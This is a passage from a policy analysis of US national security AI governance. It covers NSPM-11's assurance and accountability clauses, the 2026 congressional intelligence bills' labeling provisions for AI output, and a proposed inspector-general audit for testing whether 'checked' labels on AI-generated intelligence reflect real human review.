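The four pillars of NSPM-11 are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The assurance clause requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and requires agencies to test them. Reliability means that a system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions. Controllability means that people can monitor what it does and correct it. These requirements apply to systems, so an agency could meet them all and still send a commander a false ship count without indicating that nobody had checked it.

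Much of the assurance clause is about suppliers. No company may disable or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This could help recipients indirectly, because the error rate an agency has measured for a model may no longer apply if the supplier replaces the model without telling the agency.

The accountability clause forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for ensuring that "these obligations" are met. It does not make anyone responsible for the accuracy of a machine-generated report, though commanders still answer for their decisions under ordinary military rules.

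NSPM-11 left the details to later documents. The 90-day deadlines fell on 3 September 2026 and the 120-day deadlines on 3 October.

| Due | What agencies had to produce | What it could mean for a recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | a policy for governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements | the likeliest place for a new rule on labels or review |
| 3 September | an updated directive on autonomous weapons | little, since it covers weapons and not reports |
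| 3 September | a classified annex | possibly rules that outsiders cannot see |
| 3 October | standard methods for testing AI | error rates that agencies can compare |
| 3 October | a joint strategy for AI risk, with baseline security practices | better protection against tampering |
| 3 October | a training curriculum on what AI can and cannot do | staff who know what to ask |

Other deadlines covered computing power, faster purchasing, security partnerships with companies, shared data and models, and a reserve of outside AI experts. It is unclear which of these documents agencies have finished. The lack of a public version would not prove that a document is unfinished, because the testing methods go to White House officials first and agencies will publish them only "where appropriate".

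The Pentagon issued one set of AI procedures in this period. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed them on 31 August, and they took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). They govern how the Pentagon writes software with AI's help, so they don't cover how an analyst should check a chatbot's claim about a ship.

### Why the administration wants speed, and what critics answer

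In NSPM-11, the White House blames earlier administrations for slowing AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and for relying too much on single suppliers. It argues that competitors meanwhile kept fielding their own systems with little regard for human oversight. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) adds that NSM-25 burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and that demand for AI is surging. NSPM-11 also aims to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security personnel.

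This argument is partly persuasive, because risk assessments and tests take time, and analysts can't benefit from a better model while they wait for permission to use it. But it hardly applies to the warning on AI-only reports, which software can add almost instantly.

Commentators disagree about how much NSPM-11 changed, partly because they compare it with different policies. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, compares it with Trump's 2025 orders and finds it more cautious, citing its requirement for rigorous testing. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) compares it with NSM-25 and finds that NSPM-11 discarded several layers of review before deployment and that its accountability language has little enforcement behind it. The privacy group EPIC was harsher, accusing the administration in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum,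 Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

Two former officials, Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, gave a more mixed verdict in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* for the Council on Foreign Relations. Horowitz, who also co-wrote the paper on the aircraft-recognition experiments, saw more continuity than change in the policy but doubted that everyone would trust this White House to carry it out. NSM-25 had also called for "responsible speed", which supports his view of the general direction. But the policy on AI-only reports changed sharply, because the ban on sending them without a warning ended and no public rule replaced it.

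Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, approved of requiring both speed and safeguards. But Nguyen cautioned that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it", and wanted Congress to write the memorandum's assurance and accountability measures into law.

### The Pentagon's strategy and the missing common standard

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth introduced an AI Acceleration Strategy meant to create an "AI-first" force. Schuler describes plans for AI to support decisions from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. A separate project is supposed to turn intelligence into military capability faster. The Pentagon has kept its older principles, which require AI systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and people to exercise appropriate judgment over their use.

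Principles this general let each organization decide what counts as a check. This is consistent with CNN's finding that there is no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Two organizations could both mark a notice "checked" when only one had looked at the evidence.

A common standard could let agencies choose their own methods, since checking a count of bombers is quite different from checking a chatbot's summary of ten intercepts. The agencies would all need to use the word "checked" only for real human review, so that the label means the same thing to a commander wherever the product came from.

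### The senators' letter

In September 2026, days after CNN published its story about the Chinese ship, Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, asking for investigations. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes the letter at length. The senators wanted inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to examine both the ship report and the Minab strike. They also wanted the inspectors to find out whether AI-enabled targeting had led to other serious, undisclosed failures, and to make more of their findings public.

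In the letter, the senators criticized the withdrawal of NSM-25 and a Pentagon strategy that, in their view, treats governance as an obstacle to adopting AI. They compared the strategy to the technology industry's motto "Move Fast and Break Things". They relied on press reports for both incidents and offered no new evidence about either.

One of the senators' demands was that strong standards ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". This is impossible because no review catches everything. An agency that took the demand literally would have to stop using AI or stop admitting mistakes. It would be more useful to demand that agencies measure how often errors get through and tell recipients which products nobody has checked.

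It is unclear whether Hegseth or Clayton replied, or whether an inspector general opened an inquiry, which could begin without any public announcement.

### What Congress has proposed

The fullest proposals are in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the annual bill that authorizes spending by the intelligence agencies. Its sections on AI would do the following:

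| Section | What it would do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 702 | make the director of national intelligence review AI used in lethal targeting, and report whether a person must review its output before an agency sends it | asks about human review but does not require it |
| 703 | order a study of whether to identify intelligence that AI generated or materially changed | a study, not a rule |
| 703 | require a policy on AI agents, which can act on computer systems by themselves | the director need only consider requiring logs of what they do |
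| 705 | require reports to Congress every 180 days on planned new uses of AI | classified, and ends in October 2032 |
| 706 | require visible labels on AI output | only for intelligence that could inform lethal targeting |
| 707 | pay for research on how AI could cause unintended escalation | research only |

Section 703 seems to treat the labeling of AI-generated intelligence as an open question, even though ICD 505 already calls for a notice. Section 603 would put the analytic standards of ICD 203 into law. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes these standards as being for all-source products, so they may not cover an automated count from one satellite image.

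The labels in section 706 are the closest thing to a replacement for the 2024 warning, and in some ways they are better. Each would identify the AI system, its task and a contact, and would have to stay prominent for anyone who later used the data on an intelligence community system. But the label would not have to show whether a person had checked the result. The contact could be an agency's chief AI officer, who might know how the model performs but not whether a particular result, such as a report that a ship has left port, is correct.

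Senator Mark Kelly's office says in *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill* that the labels cover "all outputs" and are visible to military personnel, to prompt extra validation where appropriate. The bill is narrower. An officer using an intelligence community system would see the label, but the bill does not protect the label once somebody copies the data to a combatant command's own system.

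Section 706 would probably not have helped in either of the two recent cases. The analyst who wrote the ship report worked for a special operations command, and a plan to board a ship is not obviously lethal targeting. At Minab, the central error was an old label in a database that people maintained by hand. The bill's logging provision would probably have missed the ship report too, because its definition of an AI agent excludes systems that only inform or advise a person.

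The House bill puts more emphasis on adoption. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* reports that the bill would "significantly" increase funding for the most advanced models and establish in law a chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community. The Biden administration appointed one, but it is unclear whether anyone holds the job now. The Senate bill assigns its labeling study to that same officer, so a vacancy could delay the study. The House bill would also give the intelligence community's inspector general law enforcement powers.

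The Senate committee approved its bill by 14 votes to 3 on 20 May 2026. In the published dissents, Senators Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich objected to the handling of classified activities, and Wyden also to weaker oversight and whistleblower protection, but neither objected to the sections on AI. The House committee approved its own version in July. When the Senate committee published its report on 5 August, its bill was on the Senate calendar and neither version was law. Committee approval does not guarantee that a provision will survive, since the House's 2025 proposals on open-source intelligence did not make it into that year's final bill.

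### An audit an inspector could run

An inspector can check whether labels are true without a new law, because a label such as "checked by J. Ortiz" is a factual claim that can be tested. The audit should involve both the intelligence community's inspector general and the Pentagon's, because many products begin in an intelligence agency and end up in a combatant command.

The inspector should decide what counts as failure before looking at any results:

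| Step | Result that shows failure |
|---|---|
| Draw a sample | the agency cannot list or retrieve everything it sent |
| Compare labels with logs | a label records a check that the log contradicts |
| Interview reviewers | a reviewer could not see the evidence or could not stop the product |
| Test reviewers | they catch clearly fewer errors than the agency assumes |
| Trace briefings | an unchecked claim appears without its warning |
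| Count corrections | the agency corrects far fewer errors than it makes |

Suppose an agency sent 30,000 products in three months, with 24,000 labeled as unchecked, 5,000 labeled as checked, and 1,000 without a label. The inspector draws the sample from the system that delivered the products, since the production office's list may leave some out. A simple random sample of 300 would contain only about 50 products labeled as checked. A false "checked" label does the most harm, so the inspector instead picks 150 of these products at random, along with 100 labeled as unchecked and 50 without a label.

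For each "checked" label, the log should show that the named reviewer opened the evidence before the product went out, and that nobody changed the product afterwards. If the log shows that reviewers never opened the evidence for 12 labels in a random sample of 150, the false-label rate in the sample is 8 percent. Allowing for chance, the rate across all 5,000 labels is probably between 5 and 13 percent, or about 230 to 670 false labels.

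For the 50 unlabeled products, the inspector can instead search the agency's chatbot records for questions about the same subject shortly before an analyst filed each report. This might turn up a report like the one about the Chinese ship. If analysts could have used a chatbot that keeps no records the inspector can see, the right entry is "unknown", not "passed".

Interviews help explain the logs. The inspector should speak to reviewers without their supervisors present, choosing some whose logs look bad and some whose logs look fine. The inspector should show each one a recent product and ask what evidence they opened, what else could have explained it, and what happened the last time they stopped a product. A log may show that an image was on a reviewer's screen for ten minutes, but the reviewer may say that the source behind the main claim was on a network they could not use. If several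 reviewers say that a supervisor overruled them whenever they stopped a product, the review is nominal, however good the logs look.

The inspector then tests the reviewers with planted errors and chooses the errors and the timing without telling the reviewers' managers. The result matters most when the agency has used an assumed catch rate to decide which products can go out unchecked. If it assumed 75 percent and the reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 50 and 69 percent. The agency would have to retrain its reviewers, give them more time or reconsider what it sends.

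The inspector should trace claims both forward and backward. To trace forward, the inspector starts with the 100 unchecked products and searches later summaries, slides and copies made for allies to see where each claim went. If 40 briefings repeat one of these claims and 14 of them omit the warning, 35 percent of those briefings have misled their readers about how the claim was produced. To trace backward, the inspector picks a few important decisions, such as orders to board a ship, and follows the claims behind them to the original evidence. This can turn up a product that the sample missed, or reveal that three reports supporting an order all came from one chatbot answer.

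Finally, the inspector compares the number of corrections with the number of errors. Few corrections could mean that the products are accurate or that nobody is looking for mistakes. To find out which, experienced analysts review the 100 unchecked products against their evidence. If 6 are wrong, about 1,440 of the 24,000 are probably wrong, and even a cautious estimate is about 670. If the agency issued only 90 corrections in those three months, it left most of its errors uncorrected.

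For each correction, the inspector should record how long it took and how many of the original recipients received it. The inspector should also count filed warnings that nobody acted on, such as the analyst's reported 2019 note about the school in Minab.
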